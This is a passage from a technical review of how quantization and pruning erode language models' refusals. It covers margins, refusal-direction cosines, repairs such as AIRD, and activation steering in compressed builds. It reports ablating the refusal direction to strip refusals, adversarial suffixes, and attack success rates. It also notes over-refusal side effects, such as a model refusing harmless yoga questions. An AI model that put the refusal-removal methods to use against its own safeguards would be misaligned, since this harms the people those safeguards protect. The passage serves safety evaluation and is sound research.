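The results for Qwen2.5-7B are more extreme. The paper's results table shows its perplexity rising from 6.52 at 16 bits to 1,803 at 6 bits, a 277-fold increase, although the text calls it a 1,803-fold increase. At 6 bits, the model still kept 13 of its 18 refusals on a small set of direct harmful requests. Its ability to follow exact instructions declined before its refusals did. At 8 bits, its pass rate on IFEval, which tests this ability, fell from 69.5 to 59.9 per cent, while it lost almost no refusals on AdvBench.

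At 4 bits, the same model refused 10 per cent of AdvBench requests and 97 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts. Its perplexity was near 45,000, so many of its replies were probably broken text, which the classifier had to label as refusal or compliance. The classifier agreed with human labels on 94 per cent of 200 replies, but that sample covered only four models and a few settings.

The FP8 caches in vLLM produced a clearer loss, because Qwen2.5-7B refused 99 of 100 requests beforehand. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format in which the gap between allowed values grows with the size of the number. The e5m2 version, which can store 16, 20, 24 and 28 but nothing in between, lowered refusals to 69 of 100. The e4m3 version, which has steps half as large in that range, lowered them to 93. This is direct evidence of lost refusals on ordinary serving software. The comparison lists no perplexity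 for these caches, so it doesn't show whether a capability test would have caught the problem.

### The first few tokens

Another explanation is that refusal depends on only a few tokens of the reply, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue. Xu and colleagues cite Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Safety alignment should be made more than just a few tokens deep* that alignment mostly affects how a reply begins.

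Such an effect could easily be too small to notice in perplexity. If quantization lowers the log-probability of the first five tokens of a 500-token reply by 0.5 nats each and leaves the rest unchanged, the average log-probability per token falls by 0.005 nats and perplexity rises by about half a per cent.

Xu and colleagues examined replies that changed from refusal to compliance after compression, and recorded the first token at which each differed from the original model's reply. In Mistral-7B at 4 bits, 4 of the 50 replies first differed at the first token, 37 between the second and tenth, and 9 later. In Qwen2.5-7B, all 465 differed at the first token. They attribute this to refusal depending on one early layer in Qwen and on many layers in Mistral.

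These positions don't yet show that early tokens are special for refusal. Replies that kept the same label may also have diverged within ten tokens, since even a good build changes the wording of most replies. A model as damaged as the 4-bit Qwen would probably get the first token of a recipe wrong too. The same count for harmless requests would provide a comparison.

Making the compressed and original models start their replies with the same tokens is a better test of this explanation. Kaya found that 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B then no longer differed from its original on jailbreak prompts, as the explanation predicts. But 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B was more harmful than its original even when the first eight tokens were fixed, so the change must have come from later in the reply.

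### Narrow margins

A decision margin is how far a model is from choosing differently, such as the log-probability of refusing minus that of complying. A shift of 0.2 toward complying reverses a refusal with a margin of 0.1, but not one with a margin of 3.

Quantization can flip many decisions while hardly changing a model's probabilities. Suppose two options are equally likely and quantization shifts their log-odds by a small amount δ. The KL divergence from the original is then about δ²/8, but the number of flips is roughly proportional to δ, because every decision with a margin below δ is at risk.

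| Shift in log-odds | KL divergence | Flips, if one decision in ten has a margin below 1, evenly spread, and every shift goes the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.02 nats | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.005 nats | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.00125 nats | 1% |

Flips grow with the square root of the divergence, so making the divergence four times smaller only halves them. Felicio also models top-token changes as growing with the square root of KL divergence and with the number of near-ties, and the measured exponents were close to one half. If the reference text resembles what the original model would write, the rise in log-perplexity is about equal to the KL divergence. A half per cent rise in perplexity could therefore accompany a shift of 0.2 in the odds of refusing.

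Other researchers think that quantization also makes the margins themselves smaller. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose the approximation

new margin = c × old margin + b

with c usually below one. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small model that picks one option from a list, they report that the fit predicts flip rates for 16 language models. Shrinkage alone can't flip anything, since 0.8 times a positive margin is still positive. It takes a negative b, or random scatter around the line. With c at 0.8 and b at −0.3, a margin of 2 becomes 1.3, but a margin of 0.3 becomes −0.06 and the decision changes.

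*Sirius-Tiamat* found a different pattern in its own model. The slope c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, while b fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits and the scatter grew. At each bit width, margins fell by a roughly constant amount instead of shrinking in proportion to their size. Some of that drop would occur even if the noise were unbiased, because the highest-scoring of several competing options is often one whose score the noise has raised.

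*HiFA4* (2026), which describes a way to run attention at 4 bits, provides some evidence of narrower margins in language models. A direct 4-bit version had smaller gaps between its top two options even on questions it still answered correctly, so the change didn't show up in accuracy.

The original model's margins are a good predictor of which decisions will flip. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, when a decision that flipped at 4 bits was paired with one that didn't, the flipped decision had the smaller original margin in 91 per cent of pairs. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested reward models, which score how good a reply is, in 30 combinations of model and quantization method. In every combination, at least 88.9 per cent of the flips involved a margin less than twice the typical size of the quantization noise.

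These flips can nearly cancel out. When *The Vulnerability Window* used Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, plain 4-bit rounding changed 190 of its decisions, or 6.37 per cent. Of these, 96 went from wrong to right and 94 from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by only 0.07 points. Dutta and colleagues found the same near-balance on capability benchmarks in 2024.

Bias tests also show this pattern, since the flips Hua and colleagues found came mostly from uncertain answers. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), which tested models that call software tools, quantized models mostly made the same mistakes as the originals, but more often. Only 0.18 per cent of the errors were new, presumably because a small change to a model is most likely to move the second-ranked option into first place.

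Kaya describes a 2026 experiment in which Razan and Shivam applied the idea to refusal. They measured margins at the first token and compared real 4-bit errors with random noise in the weights. The refusals with the smallest margins in the original model broke first, but the random noise predicted too few flips. *The Vulnerability Window* also found more flips than random noise predicted in two of its six tests with judges. For Qwen2.5-3B compressed to 4 bits by plain rounding, the prediction was 23.6 per cent and the result was 37.6 per cent.

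Margins may also explain why refusal looks more fragile than accuracy in well-aligned models. When compression flips a model's exam answers, the changes from wrong to right largely offset those from right to wrong. But a model that already refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests has almost no refusals to gain, so nearly every flip turns a refusal into compliance.

### Telling the explanations apart

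The three explanations can all be true at once. The refusal directions could determine how much noise reaches the decision whether to refuse, the margin could determine how much noise that decision can withstand, and the first few tokens could determine when the model makes it. The explanations still predict different results in some experiments.

If refusal depends on unusually weak directions, it should fail before perplexity rises, and the models with the lowest α should lose it first. But in most of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, perplexity rose first, and nobody has yet compared α across those models. A direct test would compare noise added only along the refusal directions with an equal amount added only outside them. If the explanation is right, noise along the refusal directions should remove refusals and barely affect perplexity.

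If the first tokens matter most, giving the compressed model the first ten tokens of the original's refusal should restore most of the lost refusals. If small margins between refusing and answering are the cause, the original's probabilities should identify the requests at risk. Harmless requests near the boundary should also flip, and in a model that refuses only some harmful requests, compression should turn some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals. The results for Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B fit this well.

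Unbiased noise can't explain the largest collapses, though. Xu and colleagues calculate the chance that a request with margin m stops being refused as

Φ(−m/σ)

where σ is the size of the noise at the decision and Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The chance is 2 per cent when the margin is twice the noise and 31 per cent when it is half the noise, but it never reaches 50 per cent for a request that the original refused. Yet Qwen2.5-7B lost 90 per cent of its refusals at 4 bits, and Gemma-2-9B went from losing 0.8 per cent at 3 bits to 92 per cent at 2. Losses this large require errors that push most requests the same way, or a model too damaged to process the request at all. Perplexity was in the thousands in both cases, so the second explanation is plausible.

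In milder cases too, the amount of noise doesn't fully determine how much refusal is lost. Quantizing the first seven layers of Mistral-7B's cache to 3 bits removed 89.5 per cent of its refusals on a small set of prompts, while quantizing all 32 layers removed 60.5 per cent. If the errors added up, quantizing all the layers should have removed more refusals. This fits Kaya's finding that the effect on refusal depends on the particular error as well as its size.

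### Repair as a test

If refusal and capability depend on different parts of a model, we should be able to restore one without changing the other. The repairs that Xu and colleagues tested on the KV cache are listed below, with the share of refusals lost on AdvBench.

| Model and cache | Repair | Lost before | Lost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | First two layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
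| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | Group-64 | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | Group-64 | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | Group-64 | 15.2% | 7.3% |

These repairs are useful, though the one for Qwen increases the cache's memory use by only 7 per cent and the one for Phi by 47. But they are weak evidence on whether refusal is separable from capability, because smaller rounding errors help both. Keeping Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits probably also restored its ability to write ordinary text. Measuring perplexity before and after each repair would show how much of the improvement was specific to refusal.

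PCR is also a weaker guide to repair than its record suggests. It predicted the right direction for all ten models in one test, but always predicting an improvement would have done about as well, because finer scales nearly always reduce rounding error. Qwen, Yi-1.5-9B and Phi had similar PCRs, between 50 and 56 per cent, but received quite different repairs. PCR also changes with the prompts. For Yi-1.5-9B, it was 50 per cent on the 20 calibration prompts and 90 per cent on 200 new ones.

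Two harder tests gave mixed results. The first rotated the keys and values before rounding, which spreads large values over many channels. At 2 bits, this cut the share of refusals Gemma lost from 91.7 per cent to zero but raised Qwen's from 80.2 to 92.4, in line with their PCRs of 100 and 55. The second switched to KIVI, which gives each key channel its own scale. It restored about 22 per cent of the lost refusals in both DeepSeek-7B and Qwen at 2 bits, although DeepSeek's PCR was 88. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that PCR predicts whether a repair will help better than it predicts how much.

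Other repairs target alignment more directly. In their Q-resafe study, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found safety losses in every quantization method they tested and proposed a way to repair them. They train the quantized model to prefer safe replies, adjusting mainly the weights that matter most for safety, and report that this restores safety to near the original model's level with little loss of general usefulness. *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* (2025) uses a contrastive loss during quantization to push the quantized model towards the chat model's behaviour and away from the pretrained model's. These two uncompressed models share most of their knowledge, so they differ mainly in what post-training added.

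If further training makes a compressed model refuse requests again while its capability scores hold steady, then refusal can change without much effect on those scores, as ordinary safety training already suggests. The training may also teach the model new refusals instead of recovering the original's, so the repaired model could match the original's refusal rate while refusing different requests, including a larger number of harmless ones.

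Critical weight protection avoids this problem because it involves no retraining. It identifies the weights that matter most for fairness and safety and keeps them at higher precision than the rest. A stricter test of separability would do the reverse and round only those weights. If refusals disappeared while accuracy held, and rounding an equal number of other weights reduced accuracy but preserved refusals, that would be strong evidence that refusal and accuracy depend on different parts of the model.

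## Does an unchanged refusal direction mean that refusal is unchanged?

Some compressed models refuse far less often than their originals even though their refusal direction is almost exactly the same, and one pruned model refused about as often as before with a very different direction. Comparing refusal directions is therefore an unreliable safety test, although it is convenient because it takes only a few hundred short prompts and needs no judge to label replies.

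### How researchers choose and test the direction

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. It varies with the layer and the token, so a researcher has to choose where to measure it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) computes a candidate direction at every layer for each token that the chat format puts between the request and the reply. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates.

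To compare candidate directions without generating whole replies, they use the log-odds that the first token of the reply opens a refusal, such as the "I" in "I cannot". A score of zero means the model is as likely to open with a refusal as not. They pick the candidate whose removal lowers this score the most on 32 harmful requests. Adding the candidate must also raise the average score on 32 harmless requests above zero, and removing it must barely change the model's predictions on those harmless requests (a KL divergence below 0.1 nats). They exclude candidates from the last fifth of the layers, because removing one might simply stop the model from writing "I".

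Arditi and colleagues then tested the chosen direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They first removed it at every layer and token to see whether refusal depends on it. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the removal, and refused far fewer afterward. When the direction was instead added at one layer, to test whether it is enough to cause refusal, the models refused 100 harmless requests. For example, Gemma-7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

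Editing the weights so that no layer can write along the direction has the same effect permanently. In the largest model of each family, this edit changed scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K by at most 1.5 points. A model can therefore lose most of its refusals and keep its capabilities, at least when someone removes the refusals on purpose.

One direction doesn't account for all refusals, though. The edited Llama-2-7B fulfilled 79.9 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench without its default system prompt, but only 22.6 per cent with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ, and that some components of refusal remain after a direction is removed. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a model's representation of a request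 as harmful from its tendency to refuse. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represents the request as harmful but answers it anyway, and a compressed model could do the same.

### Directions in pruned and quantized models

Chhabra and Khalili repeated this selection on compressed copies of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They quantized the models to 8 bits with LLM.int8() and AWQ, and pruned half of the weights with Wanda or by magnitude. They calibrated Wanda on either safety text (harmful requests and Llama-2's refusals) or general text (ordinary instructions, none of them safety-related). They left out magnitude pruning of Llama-3 because it damaged the model too much.

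Every build had a single direction that passed both tests. Removing it made the build answer harmful requests, and adding it made the build refuse harmless ones. But a build can pass these tests and still refuse much less often than its original. The magnitude-pruned Llama-2 passed them while complying with 60 per cent of harmful requests.

The table compares each build's refusal direction with the original's. Attack success is the share of 100 AdvBench requests that got a reply without a refusal phrase. In the last column, the requests also include a string of characters designed to prevent refusal.

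| Model | Chosen layer | Chosen token | Cosine with original | Attack success | With adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 14 | last | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Llama-2, LLM.int8() | 14 | last | 0.996 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-2, AWQ | 14 | last | 0.996 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-2, Wanda, general text | 14 | fifth from last | 0.539 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-2, Wanda, safety text | 12 | fifth from last | 0.351 | 17% | 13% |
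| Llama-2, magnitude | 12 | fifth from last | 0.337 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3, original | 12 | fifth from last | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3, LLM.int8() | 12 | fifth from last | 0.990 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-3, AWQ | 12 | fifth from last | 0.994 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-3, Wanda, general text | 12 | fifth from last | 0.902 | 4% | 13% |
| Llama-3, Wanda, safety text | 13 | fifth from last | 0.732 | 1% | 4% |

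Chhabra and Khalili conclude that pruning makes models less safe because it changes their refusal direction, and that quantized models are safer because theirs stays the same. The experiment can't establish this, because they didn't report attack results for any of the quantized builds. Their claim that quantized models are safer relies on earlier comparisons, mainly the one by Hong and colleagues. They also didn't test any 4-bit builds, which is where other studies found large losses of refusal.

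Among the pruned builds, cosine is a poor guide to safety. Two Llama-2 builds have nearly the same cosine, 0.351 and 0.337, but the build pruned with safety text complied with 17 requests and the magnitude-pruned build complied with 60. The original model complied with 16. Magnitude pruning also did more general damage. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the magnitude-pruned build scored 54.0 per cent and the build pruned with safety text scored 68.5, while guessing would score about 50. Some of the magnitude-pruned build's 60 successful attacks may therefore be incoherent replies that contain no refusal phrase.

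Results for the two Wanda builds of each model even contradict the conclusion. In all four kinds of attack that Chhabra and Khalili tested, the build with the lower cosine resisted at least as well as the one with the higher cosine. Calibrating on safety text protected refusals better, although it moved the refusal direction further.

### Why a low cosine can be misleading

Some of the drop in cosine probably comes from the choice of token. In the original Llama-2, the best candidate was at the last token before the reply, and in all three pruned builds it was four tokens earlier. The published cosines therefore compare directions from different places in the prompt, which might differ a good deal even within the original model. In Llama-3 the chosen token apparently stayed the same, and the cosines are higher. (One row of the published results gives a different token for the original Llama-3,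 but this is probably an error, since the other rows agree with what Arditi and colleagues found.)

The choice can also switch when the model has hardly changed. Suppose removing candidate A from the original model lowers the refusal score to −5.3, and removing candidate B lowers it to −5.2. If pruning changes A's score to −5.1 and leaves B's unchanged, the procedure picks B instead. A fairer comparison would use the same layer and token in both models. The cosine between A and B in the original model would also show how much of the difference comes from position alone.

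Even at the same layer, two quite different directions can work in largely the same way. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared refusal vectors made by difference of means and by two kinds of training. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, but they acted through largely the same connections in the network. Cheng and colleagues could also set as many as 85 to 96 per cent of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect. Many of the entries that cosine compares may therefore have little to do with refusal.

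### Strengthening the original direction

Chhabra and Khalili also propose a repair called AIRD, short for Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction. It edits the matrices that write the output of one layer in the pruned model:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

Here W is one of these matrices, r is the original model's refusal direction, and α is 0.01 or 0.02. The edit enlarges the part of the layer's output that already lies along r. Suppose the output is (2, 1), r is (3, 4) and α is 0.01. The dot product of the output and r is 10, so the edit adds 0.01 × 10 × (3, 4) = (0.3, 0.4). The part of the output along r grows from 2 to 2.5, and the part at right angles to r doesn't change.

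The table gives the number of successful attacks per 100 requests on the pruned Llama-2 builds, calculated from the published percentage changes.

| Llama-2 build | Plain requests | With adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, general text | 17 → 14 | 24 → 14 |
| Wanda, safety text | 17 → 10 | 13 → 11 |
| Magnitude | 60 → 48 | 35 → 30 |

Scores on five capability tests changed by at most 2 points. The improvements in refusal are mostly small, and the repaired magnitude build still complied with three times as many plain requests as the original model. Some of the Llama-3 results can't be right, because a count of one successful attack in 100 can't fall by 18.4 per cent. Chhabra and Khalili didn't measure over-refusal, so the repaired models may also refuse harmless requests more often.

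AIRD provides more evidence against using cosine as a safety test. The edit improved refusal but barely changed each build's refusal direction, which had a cosine of 0.991 to 0.997 with its direction before the edit. The magnitude build's direction had been about 70 degrees away from the original model's, and the edit turned it by less than 8 degrees, so AIRD can't work by restoring the original direction.

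The repair also suggests that the pruned models still respond to the original model's refusal direction, even where their own refusal direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.34 with it. Strengthening a random direction by the same amount would test this, but Chhabra and Khalili don't report that control.

### The same direction with fewer refusals

Kadadekar measured refusal directions in the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds of the 51-row audit, all at 4 bits, and in their six 16-bit originals. The cosine between each build's refusal direction and its original's was above 0.97, although refusal, measured by keyword, fell by as much as 68 points.

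Kadadekar tried three other internal measurements:

- the change in the model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply
- the change in how confident the model is in its predictions
- the rounding error in the neurons that react most differently to harmful and harmless requests

Some builds kept their quality but lost refusals. Neither the cosine nor any of the other measures distinguished these builds from the rest. The p-values ranged from about 0.6 to 0.98.

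Kadadekar reports a correlation of −0.14 between cosine similarity and a score for how much the wording of refusals had changed, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. The paper gives the sample size as 17, but the reported p-value of 0.67 fits the 11 quantized builds. With 11 builds, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 in magnitude to be statistically significant.

Kadadekar also ran the originals and these builds in different programs when measuring refusal. If some of the lost refusals came from the way a program presents prompts, those losses would not require a change in the direction.

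### What cosine leaves out

Whether a model refuses a request depends on the request's value along the refusal direction and on the threshold above which the later layers produce a refusal. Cosine similarity measures neither. Suppose the threshold is 4, five harmful requests have values of 4.2, 4.6, 4.8, 7.4 and 9, and three harmless ones have values of 1, 2 and 3. The model refuses all five harmful requests. The harmful requests average 6 and the harmless ones average 2, so the difference between the averages has a length of 4. The table shows the effects of three changes.

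| Change in the build | Cosine | Length of the difference | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Every value falls by 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Every value shrinks by 30 per cent | 1 | 2.8 | 2 of 5 |
| The threshold rises from 4 to 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 of 5 |

Kadadekar leaves testing the direction's length to future work. Measuring the length as well would detect only the shrinkage. It would miss an equal fall in every value, because the fall cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. It would also miss a change in the threshold, which depends on later layers that are themselves changed by compression.

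A cosine of 0.97 also allows more change than it may seem to. The new direction is at an angle of 14 degrees to the old one, and its perpendicular part is √(1 − 0.97²) = 0.24 of its length. Suppose the build's later layers respond to the new direction, and every request has a value of −5 along the perpendicular part, which did not affect refusal in the original model. A harmful request with a value of 4.8 along the old direction then has a value of 0.97 × 4.8 − 0.24 × 5 = 3.5 along the new one. This is below the threshold, so the build answers it. The build also answers the requests at 4.2 and 4.6, again leaving two refusals out of five.

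### Where prompts fall along the direction

For each prompt, Kaya measured how far along the original's refusal direction the activations were just before the model began generating, in both the original and the build. This number is called the projection. A lower projection should mean fewer refusals, so the two columns of changes below should have opposite signs. The table includes some of the artificial copies that reverse, halve or double the rounding error. The last column is in percentage points.

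| Copy | Setting | Change in projection | Change in harmful or compliant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | forced start | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, half-size error | forced start | −0.36 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, double-size error | forced start | −2.16 | +10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mirror image | forced start | +0.13 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 | forced start | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | free start | −1.42 | −2.3 |
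| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | free start | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mirror image | free start | −0.13 | +3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, double-size error | free start | −0.33 | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | forced start | +0.11 | 0.0 |

In the settings where the ordinary 4-bit builds' behaviour changed, their projections moved in the predicted direction, and those of their mirror images moved the other way. But projections also moved in some settings without a matching change in behaviour. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B had a projection almost as low as the ordinary 4-bit build's but didn't produce more harmful replies. In the free start, the ordinary 4-bit build's projection fell further, with no significant change in compliance. The Llama copy with doubled error had the largest drop in compliance, but its projection moved opposite to the prediction.

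Across all the copies Kaya tested, the correlation between the two changes was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B (15 copies, p = 0.10) and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B (14 copies, p = 0.047). Projection seems to contain some information about refusal, but not enough to approve or reject a build. One likely reason is that the changes are averages over many prompts, while the prompts near the threshold are most likely to flip.

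Xu and colleagues measured quantization error in the KV cache of two models. Giving each channel its own scale restored many of the lost refusals in one model but few in the other. At the layer that mattered most for refusal, the error projected 8.2 times more strongly onto the refusal direction in the model where few were restored. This supports the idea that error along the direction is especially harmful, but the study compared only two models.

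## Does activation steering still work after compression?

Developers can also control a model by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations while it writes. In two studies from autumn 2026, this worked about as well in 8-bit and 4-bit builds as in the original models. The studies covered sentiment, length and toxicity, but not refusal.

### Direction, effect, coefficient and cost

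Compression could change the steering vector's direction, weaken its effect at a given coefficient, change the coefficient needed for a given effect, or change how much capability the model loses in reaching that effect. Each of these can change without the others. The made-up example below uses a vector that makes replies more positive.

| | Original | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Positive replies without steering | 40% | 40% |
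| Positive replies at a coefficient of 10 | 70% | 64% |
| Coefficient that makes 70% of replies positive | 10 | 12 |
| GSM8K accuracy without steering | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K accuracy when 70% of replies are positive | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Steering decay is how much less effect a steering vector has on the compressed model than on the original at the same coefficient. At a coefficient of 10, steering adds 30 points in the original model and 24 in the compressed one, a decay of 20 per cent. Raising the coefficient to 12 in the compressed model makes up for the loss.

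Bhandari and Wade measure what steering costs at equal effect, which they call the iso-effect capability cost:

cost = cap(0) − cap(α*)

Here cap(α) is the model's accuracy at coefficient α, and α* is the coefficient that produces the chosen effect. In the example, steering lowers accuracy by 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 for the original and 0.86 − 0.83 = 0.03 for the build, a difference of −0.01. The steered build is still 3 points less accurate than the steered original, because compression had already lowered its accuracy by 4 points.

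Researchers have no agreed measure of steering decay. Bhandari and Wade report the ratio of coefficients and the difference in cost. The other study, *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026), compares how much toxicity remains at the same steering strength. Neither gives a decay figure like the 20 per cent above.

A single figure would also be ambiguous, so steering has to be tested at several coefficients. Suppose steering an original model adds 20 points at a coefficient of 4 and 40 points at 8, where the effect levels off. In two compressed builds, it adds only 10 points at a coefficient of 4, a decay of 50 per cent. One build needs twice the coefficient for the same effect, so it still reaches 40 points at 16. The other gets half the effect at every coefficient, so it never exceeds 20 points.

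Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found this problem when comparing steering in chat with steering in agents that use tools. For Llama-3.1-8B, the effect in the agent ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 times the effect in chat, depending on the coefficient. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the agent looked less responsive than the chat model at some coefficients and more responsive at others. Pinto therefore compares the midpoints of the two response curves, which for Llama were at coefficients of 4.84 in chat and 5.85 in the agent. The same method would work for comparing an original model with its compressed build.

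### How far the vector turns

Bhandari and Wade tested four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared each 16-bit original with its 8-bit and NF4 versions. One steering vector made replies more positive, and another made the model's reasoning longer. They added each vector at a single middle layer. They used Gemma only in the length experiment, because steering its sentiment required a coefficient range about ten times as wide as for the other three models.

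A new vector was computed inside each compressed build, from the same pairs of texts as for the original model, and the whole experiment was repeated with five different samples of text. The cosine between a build's vector and the original's was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 in NF4. Llama's vectors changed direction the most, with NF4 cosines of 0.945 to 0.962, and Gemma's changed the least.

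If two vectors have the same length, the distance between their tips is √(2(1 − cosine)) times that length. This is 6 per cent of the length at a cosine of 0.998, 14 per cent at 0.990 and 33 per cent at 0.945.

A vector also changes when researchers compute it from different examples, and the size of that change gives a scale for judging these gaps. Makarov made this comparison on two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, using the difference between average activations on toxic and non-toxic comments as the vector. In NF4, the vector had a cosine of 0.993 to 0.996 with the original model's vector and moved by 11 to 13 per cent of its length. Makarov estimates that this is 0.7 to 1.5 times as far as a completely new sample of comments would move it. At 8 bits, the cosine was at least 0.9998. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) measures the noise floor for comparisons of this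 kind under quantization.

As with the refusal direction, a high cosine similarity doesn't show that a model's behaviour is unchanged. For steering, though, researchers can add the vector and measure the effect.

### What equal steering costs

For sentiment, Bhandari and Wade had a classifier score replies at a range of steering coefficients. They set the target at half of the largest effect in the original model, then found the coefficient that reached the target for each build of the model. If reaching the target lowered the original model's GSM8K score by 10 points or more, they reduced the target to 40 per cent of the largest effect, and then to 30.

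The quantized builds needed 0.74 to 1.12 times the original model's steering coefficient, with no consistent direction, so quantization didn't make these models generally harder to steer. An earlier pilot at a different layer had suggested a ratio of 1.1 to 1.2, but the main experiment didn't reproduce this. The original's coefficient could still be a poor choice for a particular build. For example, it would overshoot the target on a build that needs only 0.74 times as much.

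Steering the original models to the target lowered their GSM8K accuracy by 2 to 5 points. The table shows each build's drop minus its original's, as a fraction of all problems, with 90 per cent intervals. Negative numbers mean that accuracy fell less in the build than in the original.

| Model | 8-bit build | NF4 build |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.011 (−0.039 to +0.016) | +0.014 (−0.016 to +0.043) |
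| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.012 (−0.039 to +0.063) | +0.012 (−0.055 to +0.079) |
| Mistral-7B | −0.024 (−0.070 to +0.022) | −0.080 (−0.135 to −0.024) |
| All three | −0.010 (−0.026 to +0.007) | −0.017 (−0.067 to +0.033) |

Bhandari and Wade chose an equivalence margin of 0.03 in either direction. The combined 8-bit interval falls within that margin, so they label the 8-bit builds equivalent to the originals and the NF4 result inconclusive. They treat both labels as descriptive because they had planned 12 combinations of model and behaviour and the table has only three.

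The 8-bit label also depends on the statistical method. The width of the combined interval matches a calculation with the normal distribution, which understates the uncertainty when there are only three models. Within each model, Bhandari and Wade use the t-distribution, which allows for small samples. If they also used it for the combined result, the interval would be about −0.039 to +0.020, and the 8-bit result would also be inconclusive. The estimates still make a large extra harm unlikely.

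The NF4 average is negative because of Mistral. Its NF4 build had already lost 18 points of accuracy before any steering, and steering then lowered its accuracy by less than it lowered the original's. Bhandari and Wade see this as partly a floor effect, since a model that solves fewer problems has fewer right answers to lose. But this can't explain the whole difference. If steering spoiled one in ten right answers in both models, accuracy would fall by 0.055 from the original's 0.545 and by 0.037 from the NF4 build's 0.365, a difference of only −0.018.

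A floor effect also can't turn an accuracy loss into a gain. The original models lost at most about 0.05 in accuracy, so a difference of −0.080 implies that steering raised the accuracy of Mistral's NF4 build by roughly 3 points or more. That could be noise, or the vector may have happened to help a damaged model, and neither is a reason to prefer this build.

The other three models lost 2 to 5 points in NF4 without steering. Bhandari and Wade report that these models varied by less than four points, but in their own figures Gemma fell five points, from 0.817 to 0.767.

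### When the test misses the steering

Bhandari and Wade first planned to measure capability with MMLU, scored in a single pass. They add the steering vector only at the last token position, so on single-pass MMLU they add it only once. When a model writes a 300-token solution, each new token becomes the last one, so they add the vector about 300 times.

MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every coefficient, even strong ones. Adding the steering vector at every token of the question instead lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.36. The flat scores had come from the test's design, so the researchers switched to GSM8K, which has the model write out solutions. A developer who checks a steered model on a multiple-choice benchmark could easily conclude, wrongly, that steering hadn't harmed its capabilities.

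The program that extracted final answers on GSM8K had missed some correct ones. Fixing it changed the scores of 1,644 answers in the sentiment experiment. One run on Llama had appeared to lose too much accuracy to be usable, but its accuracy was normal after the fix.

### When the model collapses

Steering the length of reasoning worked much less smoothly than steering sentiment. With positive coefficients, replies first grew gradually. Qwen's median reply, for example, went from 203 to 258 tokens as the coefficient rose from 0 to 40. At higher coefficients, replies ran on towards the 2,048-token limit, and eventually none ended properly. With negative coefficients, replies shortened somewhat, and then the models abruptly began to return nothing.

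| Model | Average length of activations | Coefficients with few failures | Most shortening before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267 | −40 to +40 | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to +8 | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to +4 | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403 | −200 to +200 | 12% |

Each steering vector has a length of 1, so the coefficient equals the length of the vector added to the activations. With a coefficient of 8, that vector is nearly as long as Llama's activations but much shorter than Gemma's, so coefficients can't be compared between models.

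Compression barely changed these curves or the points of collapse, but the safe range of coefficients can be narrow. In one run, the median reply of Mistral's 8-bit build reached 643 tokens at a coefficient of 5, just past the end of its range. A coefficient near the edge of the original's safe range could fall outside the build's, even if the two ranges differ only slightly.

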